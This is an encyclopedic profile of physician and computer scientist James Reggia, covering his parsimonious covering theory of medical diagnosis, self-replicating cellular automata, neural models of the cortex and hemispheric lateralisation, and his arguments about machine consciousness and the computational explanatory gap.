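# James A. Reggia: from medical diagnosis to machine consciousness

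## Who is James Reggia, and how did he formalise medical diagnosis?

James A. Reggia is a physician and a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Maryland. He began with programs that help doctors reach a diagnosis, moved on to artificial life and models of the brain, and later asked whether a machine could be conscious. Two terms recur in his later work. A neural network is a program made of many simple linked units that learns by changing the strengths, or weights, of the links. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as the redness of red or the feel of pain.

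Reggia earned an MD in 1975 and a PhD in computer science in 1981, both from Maryland, according to the *Historic ACMI Biography* from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). The American College of Medical Informatics (ACMI) elected him a fellow in 1984. His medical field is clinical neurology, according to *Jim Reggia*, a profile from the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS). Besides his professorship in computer science, he has held joint appointments at UMIACS and in the Department of Neurology in Baltimore, and he has written more than 200 refereed papers.

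Reggia's background in neurology shows in his early projects. His doctoral dissertation dealt with KMS, a system for building knowledge-based decision aids. In 1984 he and four co-authors published a clinical evaluation of computer-aided assessment for transient ischemic attacks, brief interruptions of blood supply to the brain that can warn of a stroke. In 1986 he wrote two papers with the neurologist Stanley Tuhrim, one on managing these attacks and one on whether physicians could feasibly build expert systems themselves. The funding database Grantome lists both papers under a research grant for a program to locate damage in a patient's nervous system. The program's planners thought earlier programs of this kind had lacked a "well grounded theoretical basis", and they meant to find one in the theory Reggia had been developing for several years.

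### Diagnosis as a covering problem

A doctor who suspects influenza because a patient has a fever and a sore throat is using abductive inference, which is reasoning from observations to a plausible explanation of them. Finin and Morris (1989), in *Abductive reasoning in multiple fault diagnosis*, contrast this with deduction. In deduction, if all P are Q and a is P, then a is certainly Q. In abduction, one knows that all P are Q and that a is Q, and concludes that perhaps a is P. This conclusion is uncertain because something else may explain why a is Q just as well. They also require the rule to describe a cause. Engine knock may be a reliable sign of bad timing, for example, but it doesn't explain the bad timing.

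Several diagnostic programs of the 1970s had trouble with patients who had more than one disease. Critics made this complaint about MYCIN, a rule-based program for blood infections and meningitis. INTERNIST, which covered internal medicine, diagnosed such patients in stages. It chose the best single disorder, removed the symptoms that disorder explained, and repeated the process with the rest. Finin and Morris point out that when two diseases share a symptom, this method counts it only towards the disease diagnosed first, which leaves less evidence for the other.

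Reggia thought it was a mistake to consider disorders one at a time. He based his alternative on set covering, a classic problem in mathematics. Given a list of items and a collection of sets, the task is to find a few sets that together contain every item. Diagnosis takes the same form if each disorder is treated as the set of findings it can cause, and the patient's findings as the list. In *A New Inference Method for Frame-Based Expert Systems*, Reggia, Nau and Wang (1983) generalised the mathematical problem for diagnosis. They argued that their model could handle several disorders at once and that it fitted past empirical studies of how human diagnosticians reason. Reggia also published a journal article with Dana Nau and Pearl Wang that year, *Diagnostic expert systems based on a set covering model*.

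The theory's later name, parsimonious covering theory, belongs to Reggia's work with Yun Peng, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on it at Maryland and who afterwards joined him on a 1993 paper about self-replicating structures. In its simplest form, as Peng and Reggia (1986), in *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses*, state it, a diagnostic problem has four parts:

- D, a finite set of disorders;
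- M, a finite set of manifestations, meaning symptoms and other findings;
- C, a set of causal links, each pairing a disorder with a manifestation it may cause;
- M+, the manifestations actually present in this patient.

D, M and C make up the program's general knowledge, and M+ is the set of findings in the current case. A link in C means only that the disorder *may* cause the finding. A set of disorders is a cover of M+ if every finding in M+ has at least one possible cause in the set. The cover is irredundant if removing any one disorder would leave some finding without a possible cause in the set.

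An invented example illustrates the definitions. Disorder d1 causes m1 and m2, d2 causes m2 and m3, d3 causes only m3, and d4 causes only m1. The patient has all three findings. No single disorder explains them all, but the pairs {d1, d2}, {d1, d3} and {d2, d4} do. The pair {d3, d4} fails because neither disorder causes m2. Adding d3 to {d1, d2} gives another cover, but d3 is redundant because d2 already accounts for m3. Of the sixteen possible combinations of the four disorders, eight are covers, and only the three covering pairs are irredundant.

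Before adopting irredundancy, Reggia had interpreted parsimony as the smallest possible number of disorders, which sounds like the natural reading of Occam's razor. He and Peng came to think this was wrong for medicine. Suppose one very rare disease would explain all the findings, and so would two very common diseases together. Counting disorders selects the rare disease and rejects the pair, which a doctor would still consider. Finin and Morris call this the "Rare Disease Problem". A looser rule, relevancy, requires only that every disorder in the explanation be a possible cause of at least one present finding, and it excludes too little. In the invented case all four disorders are relevant, so the rule would not exclude any of the eight covers.

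### Too many explanations

Irredundancy can still leave a doctor with a long list of possible explanations. Finin and Morris illustrate this with a car that gets poor mileage, stalls when cold, and has no headlights, using an imaginary table of fifteen faults. After the first symptom, there are six candidate explanations, each a single fault. After the third, there are twelve, each combining two or three faults.

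Reggia and his colleagues stored such lists compactly, in what they called generators. The program records "one of d1 or d2, together with one of d3 or d4" instead of writing out all four pairs. Clinicians talk in much the same way, and the program can update a generator directly for each new symptom. *A formal model of diagnostic inference. II. Algorithmic solution and application* (1985) contains algorithms in which a program repeatedly forms, tests and revises hypotheses. But a generator only shortens the list, and gives no reason to prefer one entry to another. Elpida Keravnou of University College London, reviewing Peng and Reggia's 1990 book in *Book reviews*, thought that twenty or more equally plausible answers would be unacceptable in practice, especially if each led to a different treatment.

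Peng and Reggia themselves concede in *Probabilistic Causal Model* (1990), the book's chapter on the subject, that parsimony is not enough and that a program also needs data on how common disorders are and how often they produce their effects. The obvious obstacle was the number of hypotheses to rank. Even a tightly restricted medical problem may involve 50 to 100 disorders, and 50 already allow about a quadrillion combinations.

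They attached two kinds of number to the causal network. Each disorder di has a prior probability pi, which is how likely it is before anyone examines the patient. Each link has a causal strength cij, the probability that di, when present, *causes* mj. This differs from the usual conditional probability of seeing mj in people who have di. Someone with a broken arm may also have a cough, but the causal strength from broken arm to cough is zero, because something else, such as a cold, caused the cough.

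Three assumptions then make the calculation manageable. Disorders occur independently of one another, a causal strength stays the same whatever else is wrong with the patient, and no finding appears without a disorder to cause it. From these and Bayes' theorem Peng and Reggia derive a relative likelihood for any hypothesis H, where H means that the disorders in the set are present and all others absent:

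L(H, M+) = L1 × L2 × L3

- L1 = ∏ [1 − ∏ (1 − cij)]. The inner product runs over the disorders di in H, the outer one over the findings mj in M+. It measures how well H accounts for what the patient has. A finding fails to appear only if every disorder in H fails to cause it, hence the one-minus-a-product.
- L2 = ∏ (1 − cij), over every disorder di in H and every finding mj that di can cause but the patient lacks. It penalises H for effects that ought to have shown up and did not.
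- L3 = ∏ pi / (1 − pi), over the disorders in H. It favours common disorders.

Multiplying L by a constant gives the posterior probability. The constant is the same for every hypothesis about a given patient, so a program can ignore it when ranking them. To compute the three factors, the program needs only the numbers attached to the disorders in H, not the entire knowledge base.

Suppose the priors of d1 to d4 in the invented example are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, and the strengths are 0.8 for d1–m1, 0.5 for d1–m2, 0.6 for d2–m2, 0.7 for d2–m3, 0.9 for d3–m3 and 0.4 for d4–m1. Every finding is present, so L2 is always 1.

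| Cover | L1 | L3 | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| {d2, d4} | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168 | 0.00227 | 0.00038 |
| {d1, d3} | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.360 | 0.00053 | 0.00019 |
| {d1, d2} | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448 | 0.00021 | 0.00009 |

The middle 0.8 in the last row is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), because d1 and d2 can each cause m2. On L1 alone, {d1, d2} would come first and {d2, d4} last. The priors reverse this order because d4 is ten times as common as d1, which outweighs its weak link to m1. When the probabilities of all eight covers are scaled to add up to one, {d2, d4} has about 52%, {d1, d3} 26% and {d1, d2} 13%, and the five redundant covers share the rest. The leading diagnosis is barely more likely than not, so a doctor would want to investigate further, but would know which diagnosis to test first.

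### What the probabilities revealed about simplicity

Besides sorting the list of candidate diagnoses, the formula let Peng and Reggia ask when a given criterion of simplicity is right, meaning that it keeps the most probable diagnosis among the candidates. People had previously argued for one criterion or another mostly on intuition.

Covering turns out to be a strict requirement, because if H leaves a present finding with no possible cause, one term of L1 is zero and so is the whole likelihood. Relevancy is almost always justified too. Adding an irrelevant disorder leaves L1 unchanged and multiplies the rest by pi / (1 − pi) and by the penalties for its missing effects, so it can raise the likelihood only if the disorder has a prior above one half. In medicine, even a disorder as common as a cold has a prior well below that. Preferring the explanation with the fewest disorders is reasonable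 only when all the disorders are rare and about equally so, and the causal links are fairly strong. Peng and Reggia note that priors and strengths in medicine can differ by a factor of a million. In their numerical example, a single rare disorder covers both findings with a relative likelihood of 0.00004, while a pair of more common ones reaches 0.013, about 300 times as much.

They had favoured irredundancy, and it remained a useful criterion, but they found an exception they had not expected. A redundant cover can occasionally be more probable than an irredundant cover inside it, if the extra disorder is fairly common and causes some finding much more reliably than the others do. A program that lists only irredundant covers may therefore miss the best answer. Their solution was to search in two stages. The program first uses an estimate of likelihood to find a few of the best irredundant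 covers, without generating them all, and then looks near each one for a redundant cover that scores higher. They proved that this method always finds the most probable diagnosis. Finin and Morris explain that the search can stop early because the program can calculate an upper bound on the likelihood of any hypothesis that a partial one could become, and abandon the partial hypothesis once the likelihood of a finished one exceeds that bound.

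### Critics and rivals

Peng and Reggia (1990) combined the covering theory and the probabilities in one book, *Abductive Inference Models for Diagnostic Problem-Solving*. Keravnou welcomed it as a notable addition to the field but found it hard to read and had several reservations, some of them about its scope. Abduction produces candidate explanations, but a doctor then has to reason forward from each to decide which test would distinguish them, so a theory confined to abduction is only part of a theory of diagnosis. The theory also didn't deal with time, although the order in which symptoms appear often matters. Peng and Reggia list both gaps themselves, and add that the theory gives disorders and findings no internal structure and lacks deeper models of how the body works. They had already extended it to chains of causes, with intermediate states between disease and symptom, but that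 extension did not yet include probabilities.

Almost everyone commented on how much computation the search could take. Keravnou calls the multiple-disorder problem NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows. Lucas (1998), in *Analysis of notions of diagnosis*, calls it NP-hard, and adds that later researchers had produced several algorithms efficient enough for practical use. According to Finin and Morris, the original covering algorithm takes nearly exponential time at worst, but Reggia and his colleagues reported no trouble with efficiency in any field they had tried. Their experience applies only to problems of the sizes they met. The guided search gives better grounds for optimism, though it may not find the best diagnosis quickly, even though it is guaranteed to find it.

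Reggia and his colleagues accepted that it is unrealistic to treat disorders as independent in some diagnostic problems, since one illness often brings on another, and they named this assumption as the first thing to generalise. They pointed to work by Gregory Cooper that put bounds on likelihoods without assuming full independence. Lucas raises a related limitation that is more awkward for medicine. The original theory cannot express that two disorders together hide a finding that either would produce alone. Adding probabilities does not solve this, because including another disorder in H can only raise the calculated chance of each finding. But one disease may push a blood measurement up while another pushes it down, so that the laboratory reports a normal value. ABEL, a program for disturbances of the body's salts and acidity, handled such cases by storing the size of each effect and adding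 them up. Luca Console and Pietro Torasso, who built an account of abductive diagnosis in formal logic, could also write down conditions under which causes interact. The covering theory is less expressive than their account but much easier to calculate with.

The other main rival, Raymond Reiter's theory, starts from a description of how a device behaves when every part works. It defines a diagnosis as a smallest set of parts that one must assume are broken to remove the contradiction between that description and what the device is actually doing. This suits new machines, for which nobody has yet compiled a list of faults. *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation* (Lucas, 1997) shows the theory's weakness with an electrical appliance. If one assumes that the plug is out, the model no longer predicts anything, so the contradiction disappears and the unplugged plug counts as a diagnosis, even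 if the appliance was running badly a moment before. Under the covering theory, by contrast, a diagnosis has to supply causes for the symptoms.

Yet Peng and Reggia observed that Reiter's "minimal hitting sets" correspond to their own irredundant covers. Finin and Morris describe how to translate problems between the two forms, provided that parsimony means irredundancy. The two groups had reached that reading of parsimony independently, which is a point in its favour.

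Keravnou's last complaint was that the book had theorems and algorithms but no trials of working systems against human doctors or competing programs. Peng and Reggia agreed, calling the theory "only a hypothetical model" of how people reason abductively and naming such trials as the next step. Prototypes did exist. Finin and Morris report that programs which counted disorders had performed reasonably well in real settings, but when they wrote they knew of no implementation of the probabilistic method. They also cite a survey by Reggia, Nau and two colleagues of six comparisons between Bayesian, covering and rule-based systems in medicine. No approach was clearly more accurate, and the differences came mostly from the medical knowledge put into the systems. That suggests that a better formalism would not by itself have made programs much better at diagnosis. In *An experimental study of criteria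 for hypothesis plausibility*, Tuhrim, Reggia and Goodall (1991) used experiment rather than proof to study which explanations to prefer.

Besides step-by-step searches, Peng and Reggia's 1990 book included algorithms in which the many units of a neural network work in parallel to search for the most probable set of disorders. Keravnou judged this approach promising but in need of further study. Reggia continued to work on neural networks, and by 1994 his publications, as UMIACS lists them, included a neural network for locating neurological damage, as well as papers on how maps in the cortex reorganise and how the brain adapts to injury. He returned to cause-and-effect reasoning much later, in his work on robots.

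## What did he learn from self-replicating structures and models of the cortex?

In the early 1990s Reggia and his students at Maryland began studying how simple a structure can be and still copy itself. Everything that reproduces in nature is complicated, and so were the first theoretical machines that could do it. The group thought the answer might be relevant to the origin of life, since molecules may have copied themselves before there were cells, and to proposals for machines that build things atom by atom. NASA paid for part of the work.

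They used cellular automata, which are grids of cells, each in one of a few possible states. At every step, all the cells change state together under the same rules. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its immediate neighbours, which may be the four cells that share a side with it or all eight cells around it, depending on the automaton. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, each cell is either alive or empty. An empty cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell stays alive if two or three are. Although no rule specifies movement, a pattern of five live cells called the glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. In *Cellular Automata Models of Self-Replicating Systems*, Reggia, Chou and Lohn (1998) treat the rules as the physics of a small world, an active cell as a component, and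 a connected group of active cells as a machine.

### Von Neumann's problem

The mathematician John von Neumann first used cellular automata to study self-copying, around 1950. A machine that builds its own copy from a blueprint seems to face an infinite regress. The blueprint is part of the machine, so it would have to include a picture of itself, which would include another picture, and so on. In a 2001 article for *Scientific American*, Moshe Sipper and Reggia explain that von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use the blueprint twice. The machine first follows the blueprint as instructions to build a new machine, then copies the blueprint without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine. Living cells also use DNA in both ways, a distinction von Neumann drew several years before molecular biologists did.

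His design was a universal constructor that could build anything its tape described. It covered tens of thousands of cells, each with 29 possible states. Edgar Codd later reduced the number of states to eight, but the machine was still so large that nobody had run a complete replication when Reggia and his students were writing in the 1990s.

At the other extreme, copying can be too easy. Suppose there is one kind of component, +, and a cell becomes + whenever exactly one of its four neighbours is +. A single + then turns into four, and each of those spreads in the same way. Sipper and Reggia call this trivial replication because there is essentially no machine.

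In 1984 Christopher Langton dropped the requirement that the machine be able to build anything else, but kept the requirement that it contain a recognisable set of instructions, which it must both follow and copy. His replicator is a square loop of 86 cells with a short arm at one corner. The instructions circulate in a channel of O cells, lined on both sides by a sheath of X cells. The program is ++++++LL, which amounts to "extend the arm seven cells, then turn left". Each time the program passes the corner, one copy continues round the loop and another goes down the arm, where it adds one side of a new square. After four sides the new loop closes, breaks away and starts to replicate.

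### Removing the sheath

Codd and Langton had kept the sheath because they believed that a growing arm needed it to distinguish left from right. Reggia, Steven Armentrout, Hui-Hsien Chou and Yun Peng proved them wrong in *Simple Systems Exhibiting Self-Directed Replication*, published in *Science* in 1993. In their version, a few X cells form a cap at the tip of the arm, move forward with it, and mark the direction of growth, so the rest of the sheath can be removed. Langton's program, rewritten in slightly different symbols, then runs on a loop of 32 cells and takes almost exactly as long to make a copy as before.

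They also changed the symmetry of the components. In Codd's and Langton's automata, a component has no front or back (strong rotational symmetry). Von Neumann had allowed components that point in a direction (weak rotational symmetry). The simplest replicators so far had all used components without direction, which suggested that this was the simpler choice. Reggia and his co-authors doubted it because the parts of self-copying molecules generally have an orientation, so they built both kinds of replicator and compared them.

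| Loop | Cells | Steps per copy | All rules | State-changing rules for one copy | Rules for one copy after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langton's, with sheath | 86 | 151 | 207 | 101 | 77 |
| Same program, no sheath | 32 | 150 | 177 | 104 | 71 |
| Small loop, no directions | 6 | 14 | 174 | 49 | 32 |
| Small loop, with directions | 6 | 10 | 101 | 31 | 20 |
| Smallest loop, six states | 5 | 17 | 65 | 35 | 23 |

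Reggia and his co-authors preferred to measure complexity by the number of rules that change a cell's state during one copy. Removing the sheath did not by itself reduce that number (104 rules against 101), but it made much smaller loops possible. The reduction came from those smaller loops and from the components with a direction.

The six-cell loop with directions is small enough to follow by eye. O is a plain piece of channel, L is the signal to turn left, and an arrowhead (>, ^, < or v) is the signal to grow.

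```
step 0     step 2     step 4     step 10

                                  O
                                  ^
OO         vL         OO^O<      vL LO
L>OO       OOL>       L>OOL      OO vO
                                    O
                                    O
```

The structure starts as a square of four cells with a two-cell arm on its right. Its whole program is one growth signal followed by one L. Both signals travel anticlockwise round the square, and copies enter the arm. By step 2 the growth signal has reached the tip, with L just behind it. The arm then lengthens and bends, and by step 4 its end has become a second square. At step 6 the cell that joined the squares is empty. A temporary marker starts a new arm on each square, upwards on the parent and downwards on the copy. The parent regains its original pattern at step 9, turned a quarter-turn anticlockwise, and at step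 10 the copy has the same pattern turned clockwise.

The full rule table for this loop has 101 entries, but many of them handle collisions or stop loops that have run out of room. One replication uses 58 of the rules. A program then merged rules wherever some neighbours made no difference. For example, "L always becomes O" replaces seven rules. Simulations confirmed that the 20 remaining rules produce exactly the same behaviour.

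The paper concluded that self-replicating structures need not be complex, "at least when they are viewed from an information processing perspective". That qualification is important because these grids have no counterpart to energy, raw materials or chemical accidents. The paper compared the loop to a ring of DNA-like material and the arm to a protein that reads it, but called the resemblance vague.

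### Replicators without a designer

Writing such rules by hand is slow, and a small mistake usually makes the structure fall apart, so Reggia's students looked for ways around these problems. In his dissertation, *Self-Replicating Structures in a Cellular Automata Space*, Chou (1996) did without the initial loop. He scattered loose components at random over the grid and let them move under an extended version of the Game of Life rules. Eventually, four of them form a two-by-two loop by chance. This loop is small enough that each cell has the other three as neighbours, so local rules can detect it. All four cells then mark themselves as parts of one structure, which begins to replicate.

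Loops in this world collide and dissolve. A dissolved loop usually leaves behind a marker that can lengthen another loop's program, which makes that loop's offspring larger. In one run on a 40-by-40 grid, loops two and three cells wide had appeared by step 500, and the biggest loop at step 3,000 was eight cells wide. By step 5,000 many of the large loops had destroyed one another, and only one, ten cells wide, was still intact. By step 7,500 it was gone too, and only small new loops remained. Reggia, Lohn and Chou (1998), in *Self-Replicating Structures*, report 81 simulations with different grid sizes, densities and starting arrangements. Replicators emerged in 80 of them. In the other, on one of the smallest grids, the loose components stopped moving before a loop had formed.

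The first loop arose by chance, but Chou wrote the rules, including those that recognise a two-by-two loop and set it copying. The process is therefore less like the origin of life than it may sound.

Jason Lohn worked on the other half of the problem, the rules. In *Automated Discovery of Self-Replicating Structures in Cellular Space Automata Models*, Lohn (1996) started with a small block of components and used a genetic algorithm to search for rules that would make it replicate. A typical search began with 100 random rule tables, each about 850 entries long. For up to 2,000 generations, the program ran every table, scored the results, and made new tables by mixing entries from the better ones and changing a few at random.

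The scoring was the hard part. No random table produces any copies, so a score that merely counted copies would be zero for all of them and give the search nothing to work with. Lohn and Reggia used a weighted sum instead:

F = 0.05 × growth + 0.75 × position + 0.20 × copies

Growth measures whether each type of component is multiplying, and position measures whether components keep the same neighbours as in the original block. Both can rise well before any copy appears. Under the best conditions, the search succeeded in 93% of runs for blocks of two components, 22% for three and 2% for four. The replicators it found were unlike any that people had designed. Most move across the grid and leave copies as they go.

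With a success rate of 2% at four components, the earlier method seemed unlikely to work for larger structures. More than a decade later, Pan and Reggia (2010), in *Computational Discovery of Instructionless Self-Replicating Structures in Cellular Automata*, used genetic programming, a related method that evolves programs, to find rules for structures of 50 components or more. These replicators have no arm and no identifiable instructions. They move and rotate, then split in two, and an observer cannot tell which half is the parent. In the dissertation *Artificial Evolution of Arbitrary Self-Replicating Cellular Automata*, Zhijian Pan calls the system a "replicator factory" and extends it to structures that perform a second task while they replicate.

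### Loops that solve problems

Chou had already applied replication to the satisfiability problem in his dissertation. The task is to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that make a logical formula true. It is NP-complete, like the multiple-disorder problem in diagnosis. Reggia, Lohn and Chou work through a formula with three conditions: x1 is false or x3 is true; x1 is true or x2 is false; and x2 is true or x3 is false.

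The first loop carries three undecided values, AAA, along with its copying program. When it replicates, one loop gets 0AA and the other 1AA, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The next round settles the second value and produces four loops. Meanwhile, each cell of the grid checks one of the conditions and erases any loop that violates it. The loop with 01A is erased at this stage because it breaks the second condition, so it leaves no descendants to test. After 134 steps, two loops are left, carrying the only two solutions, 000 and 111.

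The method shows that copies can carry different information and that selection can act on it. It does not make satisfiability easy, because each extra variable may double the number of candidates, while a colony on a flat grid can spread only at its edges and so cannot keep doubling for long.

### Is the copying trivial?

The six-cell loop's program has only two signals, and the rules determine most of the copy's shape, so the loop is arguably little better than the spreading +. The 1993 paper uses Langton's test to distinguish them. Even the shortest program is a distinct sequence that the loop both carries out and passes on, whereas the + carries no description of anything. Sipper and Reggia were more cautious in 2001. They admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory way to separate significant machines from trivial ones, and suggested that a real replicator should at least have several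 different components whose interactions produce the copy.

Reggia's later work makes the 1993 answer harder to defend. Pan's replicators have dozens of interacting components but no identifiable instructions, so they fail Langton's test, while a loop of five cells passes it. Either the test is too narrow or, as seems more likely, how complex a structure is and whether it contains a description of itself are separate questions.

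Researchers are still working out what counts as a replicator. In *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) review the 25 years since Hiroki Sayama's evoloops, a variant of Langton's loops that evolves by natural selection, and describe a period when the field was relatively dormant. In *Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton*, Yang (2023) presented Outlier, a rule with only two cell states that was produced by artificial evolution. From a sparse random start, small clusters form and replicate, and they can join into larger formations that also replicate. The clusters keep changing shape, which makes it hard to decide what the "self" in self-replication is. *Rethinking Self-Replication* (2025) addresses how to detect replicators in Outlier that are made up of several separate pieces.

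### Competition in the cortex

During the same years, Reggia's group built neural network models of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. When a stimulus excites one spot in a sensory pathway, the surrounding neurons often become less active. The usual explanation is that active neurons inhibit their neighbours through sideways connections, but in parts of the cortex the known inhibitory wiring does not match the inhibition that physiologists observe. In *A Competitive Distribution Theory of Neocortical Dynamics* (1992), Reggia, D'Autrechy and colleagues proposed an additional mechanism in which units compete for the activation that other units send out, and those already more active receive more.

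This can look like inhibition. Suppose a unit divides its output between two others in proportion to their activity, which is 0.6 and 0.2. The first receives 75% and the second 25%, so the gap between them widens even though nothing has inhibited the weaker one. If the shares are proportional to the squares of the activities, the competition is stronger and the split is 90% to 10%.

The mathematical analysis predicted such effects, and simulations produced them. Diffuse activity shrank to sharp "islands", edges became more pronounced, and an active spot excited its close surroundings while inhibiting a ring further out. Stronger competition produced more inhibition. However, a single neuron has no apparent means of adjusting its output to the activity of each recipient. In a companion paper, *Lateral cortical inhibition without lateral inhibitory connections* (1992), Reggia, Sutton and colleagues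 considered how the neurons of a cortical column, a small vertical group, might do this together. The theory also predicted circuits in the cortex that anatomists could look for, similar to known connections from the cortex to the thalamus.

Reggia also used competition to account for cortical maps. In the area that handles touch, for example, neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring patches of skin, and the map can change after an injury. In *Cortical Map Reorganization as a Competitive Process*, Sutton, Reggia and colleagues (1994) modelled such changes and derived a prediction that experiments could use to test part of the theory. They hoped for practical models of recovery from stroke. A research grant listed by Grantome had the same aim, and its plan was to simulate small strokes in models of the areas for touch, vision and movement and study how the maps reorganise afterwards.

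### Why language settles on one side

In most people, the left hemisphere handles most language processing. The two hemispheres differ slightly in size and other ways, and a thick bundle of fibres, the corpus callosum, connects them, but it is unclear which of these factors contributes to the left hemisphere's larger role. Reggia, Goodall and Shkuro (1998), in *Computational Studies of Lateralization of Phoneme Sequence Generation*, tested the factors in a model that let the researchers change one at a time.

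The model had a left and a right cortical region joined by a simulated corpus callosum. It had to perform a simple form of reading aloud, taking one of 50 one-syllable words and producing its speech sounds in the right order. The researchers trained the model repeatedly, making one region larger, more excitable or quicker to change its connections in learning. They also varied the influence each region had on the other through the callosum, including strong inhibition. After training, they tested the whole model and then each hemisphere alone. If one side did the task much better than the other, the function had become lateralised.

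Although nobody had assigned the task to either side, it moved readily towards the region that was larger, more excitable or faster to learn. The effect was strongest when the callosum was strongly inhibitory. Reggia and his co-authors describe many of the results as a "race to learn". A network of this kind changes its connections in response to its errors, so a side that gets ahead early probably leaves the other with fewer errors to learn from. They concluded that unequal plasticity, or capacity for change, was a critical common cause of lateralisation. To their knowledge, no earlier computer model had developed a specialised hemisphere spontaneously.

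In *A Neural Network Model of Lateralization during Letter Identification*, Shevtsova and Reggia found much the same pattern with a visual task. Levitan and Reggia (2000) got a different result for plasticity in *A Computational Model of Lateralization and Asymmetries in Cortical Maps*, which studied map formation, where the network receives no correct answers to compare its output with. Size and excitability again determined which side became dominant, but a difference in plasticity had only a temporary effect. Plasticity seems to have a lasting effect only when the network can learn from errors.

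The idea that the callosum is inhibitory is more doubtful. The evidence from people and animals is mixed, but on balance it favours a callosum that mainly excites the opposite hemisphere. The first aim of a later grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), *Models of Normal & Poststroke Hemispheric Interactions*, was to test whether models with excitatory callosal connections, in which the hemispheres compete indirectly, would fit the biological and behavioural evidence better than earlier models. The plan also included damaging one side of the models and tracking the recovery of both sides.

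Another group's model of speech, *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants*, suggests that some recovery after a stroke doesn't need the corpus callosum. The model's main version had no connections between the left and right pathways. After mild damage on the left, improvement during relearning correlated with changes in the left pathway's internal representations (0.92, against −0.04 for the right). After severe damage, it correlated more strongly with changes in the right pathway's representations (0.69, against 0.33 for the left).

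## How did he come to study machine consciousness, and what did he propose?

Reggia's models of the 1990s simulated specific brain functions, such as producing speech sounds or reorganising a map after an injury. In *The rise of machine consciousness*, Reggia (2013) surveyed work that uses computational models in the same way to study consciousness. He considered the work useful science and said it had simulated various neural, behavioural and cognitive aspects of consciousness. But he found no convincing demonstration of a conscious machine, nor clear evidence that anyone will ever build one, and he repeated this conclusion in later papers.

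Those papers distinguish simulated from instantiated consciousness. Simulated consciousness is a computer model of some aspect of consciousness, or of the brain activity or behaviour that goes with it. A machine with instantiated consciousness would actually have experiences. Reggia borrows the philosopher John Searle's example of a simulated rainstorm, which does not make the computer wet. Simulating attention likewise need not make the computer conscious. Gamez (2008) had sorted research in the field by its target: the outward behaviour that goes with consciousness, its cognitive characteristics, an architecture thought to cause or accompany it, or experience itself. Reggia counts only the last of these as instantiated consciousness and treats the rest as simulation.

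### The computational explanatory gap

In *The Computational Explanatory Gap* (2014), Reggia, Derek Monner and Jared Sylvester proposed a reason why researchers had made progress in simulating consciousness but not in instantiating it. Symbolic programs could plan and reason by following explicit steps. Neural networks, in which many units work in parallel and each piece of information is spread over many of them, were good at recognising patterns and learning routines. Nobody could explain how to get step-by-step reasoning out of such networks, although the brain evidently manages it. They called this lack of understanding the computational explanatory gap.

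Reggia, Huang and Katz (2017) point out in *Exploring the Computational Explanatory Gap* that neuroscience has the same gap. Researchers know which brain regions deal with planning and language, and a great deal about the circuits in those regions, down to the molecules, but they do not know how the circuits carry out the planning.

The computational gap differs from what philosophers usually call the explanatory gap. If scientists could follow every step by which a brain subtracts 79 from 111, they would close the computational gap for subtraction. They would still have to explain why doing the subtraction feels like anything, which is the philosophical gap.

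To connect the two, Reggia needs a further premise, that thinking has a feel of its own beyond the sensations and mental images that accompany it. Philosophers call this cognitive phenomenology. For example, a sentence in a foreign language makes the same sounds whether or not the listener knows the language, yet understanding it seems to change the experience. Opponents reply that all experience, including the experience of thinking, is ultimately sensory. Reggia and his co-authors find the case for cognitive phenomenology compelling, but they assume it rather than try to prove it.

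If the premise is right, some mechanisms of thought accompany experience and others do not, and researchers could compare them. In *Computational correlates of consciousness*, Axel Cleeremans (2005) used the title phrase for principles of information processing that distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. Reggia narrows the term to minimal mechanisms in neural networks that occur with conscious but not with unconscious cognition. Unlike a neural correlate, which may be a brain region or a chemical process, a computational correlate is abstract, so a silicon chip could have it too.

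Reggia thought psychologists had already described the gap without recognising it. They describe conscious processing as slow, limited to one task at a time and reportable, which is also how symbolic programs work. They describe unconscious processing as fast, parallel and hard to put into words, much like processing in a neural network.

### Objections and replies

Many philosophers doubt that any computation could be enough for experience. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* presents a recent version of this view, that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that AI becomes a more plausible candidate as it grows more like a brain or a living thing. Reggia and colleagues had answered earlier arguments of this sort in 2017. They noted that only birds could fly in 1900, but this did not mean that heavy machines never would. They also argued that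 the lack of an agreed definition of consciousness does not rule out research, since AI and artificial life made progress without agreed definitions of intelligence or life. And doctors routinely judge whether unresponsive patients are conscious, although nobody can observe another person's experience.

These replies show that the objections are inconclusive, but they give no positive reason to think that computation is enough for consciousness. Reggia uses the comparisons of an aeroplane, which really flies, and a simulated storm, which is not wet, and the dispute is about which one fits consciousness.

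Another objection is that the computational gap belongs to what philosophers call the "easy" problem of consciousness, which is to explain how the brain processes information. The "hard" problem is to explain experience. Reggia and his co-authors answered that researchers had failed to solve the "easy" problem since the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts first captured simple logical inferences in a neural network. They thought the brain's complexity could not be the whole reason, because symbolic programs are far simpler than brains but had done better than neural networks at high-level tasks. But philosophers call the problem easy because they can imagine what kind of solution it would have, as Reggia acknowledges, not because they expect to find it quickly. The problem's difficulty does not by itself make it relevant to experience.

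The blog Conscious Entities welcomed the 2014 paper and accepted that the gap exists, but questioned whether it is a gap between two kinds of computation. For example, fielders catch a ball by watching its angle and running forwards or backwards to compensate, without working out where it will land, though they could in principle calculate its path. If much of high-level thought works this way, the brain may have no version of a tidy algorithm for researchers to find.

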